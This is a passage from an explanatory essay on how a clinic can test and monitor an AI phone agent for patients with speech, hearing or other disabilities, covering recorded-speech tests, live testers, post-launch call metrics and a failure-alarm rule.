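Agents can sometimes be tested on real speech without live participants. Lin and colleagues played agents recordings of people speaking in ordinary, uncontrolled surroundings. A clinic's vendor could do the same with recordings of slurred or stuttered speech and repeat the test after every update. But recordings can't show how a person would react to being interrupted by the agent, or whether they would give up.

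Live tests with disabled people are still uncommon. *Large Language Models for Web Accessibility* (2026), a review of a neighbouring field, found that many studies used their authors, students or developers in place of disabled people, and that studies with disabled participants usually had only a few.

The employees whom Moharana and colleagues interviewed described some of the reasons. Teams had to justify the cost of recruiting what their colleagues saw as a niche group. One researcher wanted to study employees who used assistive technology, but her team had moved on by the time approval came. A data scientist found that some recordings in a speech dataset were unintelligible, heard from a colleague that they probably came from people with speech disabilities, and left them out of the analysis. Any success rate calculated from the remaining recordings would have been too high.

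Zhou and colleagues recommend comparing agents broadly with simulators, then having people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to check whether the conclusions hold. This is sensible for ordinary customers. For users outside the assumed interface, the clinic should give much more weight to the tests with people, because simulators are least reliable for these users. It could use synthetic callers to find obvious faults, recordings to check each update, and paid testers to decide whether the agent is ready. AFB likewise accepts AI as a complement to human usability testers but not as a replacement.

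The testers should use their own phones, relay services and speech devices, and try to complete real tasks on dummy patient records. They should be free to hang up when they normally would, since a participant who keeps trying because a researcher is watching makes the agent look better than it is.

### Monitoring after launch

The clinic will learn most easily about patients who finish their calls. The Social Security Administration, for example, surveyed callers who had spoken to an employee. *Phone-only support leaves some disabled people out* (Steenhout, 2026) describes a client who concluded from an exit survey that customers were better served by phone, although those who could not use the phone never saw the survey. Someone who hangs up because nobody understands her can also make the figures look better by lowering the average call length.

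Steenhout, an accessibility consultant, suggests counting calls that end before anyone picks up and recording those that end without the customer getting help. He also suggests putting a feedback link beside the phone number and asking disability organisations to pass it on to people who may have given up. An AI agent answers at once, so the clinic should also count very short calls and calls where the software recognised no words. Several of these from one number on the same morning suggest a patient who keeps trying. Staff could text that number to offer another way to book.

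None of this reaches people who have stopped calling, but a clinic can look for them because, unlike a shop, it knows who its patients are. Many clinics already record that a patient is deaf or needs extra time to communicate. Suppose that 160 such patients made 80 calls a month before the agent arrived and 50 afterwards, while the clinic as a whole takes 4,000. The missing 30 calls are less than 1 per cent of the clinic's total, too few to notice, but more than a third of this group's calls. The patients may have moved to the website, or it may have been a quiet month. The clinic could compare the change with that at clinics where receptionists still answer, as Wu and Meyer compared Indiana's counties. Staff should also contact some of the 160 in the way each prefers and ask whether they have stopped calling, and why.

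Regular test calls would catch a fault sooner. The clinic could have 20 new testers from a particular group ring each month, and send that group's calls straight to receptionists if three or more fail to get what they need. If the true failure rate is 1 per cent, this rule will raise a false alarm about once in a thousand months. If an update has pushed the rate to 30 per cent, the rule has a 96 per cent chance of catching it in the first month. It will often miss smaller changes, so the clinic should also repeat the larger test whenever the vendor changes the model or the speech detector.

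The clinic should set this rule before the launch, when nobody has a result to defend yet. It also has to keep enough receptionists to take the calls if the rule takes effect.
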